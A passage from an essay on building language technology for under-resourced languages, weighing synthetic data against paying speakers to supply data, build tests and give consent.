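Some communities can't wait for a grant. More than 770 applicants to LINGUA Africa received no funding, and their realistic choice may be between synthetic data and no tool at all. An imperfect translator can still be useful to someone checking a crop price or a bus timetable. Given the gains that de Gibert and colleagues achieved cheaply with synthetic data, it would have been a mistake to advise a Georgian developer to wait for human translations.

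The argument is strongest for languages like Chichewa, which models can already write fairly well but which developers have neglected. It is much weaker for languages like Hitu, where models can't write decent text and the dictionary and speakers are the scarce resources. The machine's part of the work now costs almost nothing, but that saves little money when people do most of the work.

Projects without funds can also collect human data. A little writing by one speaker helped to improve the generated Hitu, the Bhojpuri voice clones needed less than an hour of speech, and the AfirkaLLM contributors needed only a web browser. Governments can also ask citizens for data. Barker (2026), in *Africa's AI challenge*, reports that Togo has invited its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations.

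Appeals to volunteers have limits, though. The entire Common Voice scripted collection in Twi, a major language of Ghana, is 11 megabytes, which is probably less than an hour of audio. Relying on unpaid work also favours people with free time, and asks poor communities to donate what richer ones get paid for. A community that has to start with synthetic data would do best to spend its first spare money paying its own speakers for a few hours' work, above all to check the synthetic output before it spreads. The Greenlandic Wikipedia shows the harm that can result when nobody checks.

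### What only speakers can supply

A generative model can recombine its training data, but people have to supply facts that have never been written down. Vaani's photographers took new pictures in each district, and its speakers then described them. Their descriptions include local names for tools, plants and food that may never have appeared online. Software can help with this work, for instance by suggesting questions.

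Language use also changes over time. Young people in Lagos or Patna use words that were not in last year's training data and mix languages in ways that older texts don't record. Collectors can return every few years to record these changes, whereas a model can write only the language of its training period. Recordings can also go out of date, so smaller, repeated collections are more useful for tracking change than a single large one.

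Tests need real speakers more than training does, as the misleading scores on cloned children's voices showed. Good tests can also be small. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) is a Hindi speech test with just under 11 hours of audio, in 5,050 clips from 1,062 people in 102 districts. Recording that much would cost less than $2,000 at the lowest rates, although choosing the clips and transcribing them carefully costs more. The test keeps borrowed words in both scripts, a variation that a machine-written test would probably remove. A community that can afford only ten hours of recording should therefore probably keep most of them for testing.

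Only people can give consent, and a model's fluent output in a language doesn't mean that its speakers agreed to anything. A large synthetic dataset can hide the fact that nobody asked them. Staff who record people directly have to talk to them, explain the project and accept that some will refuse. Developers can also learn from refusals which uses of the language its speakers don't want.
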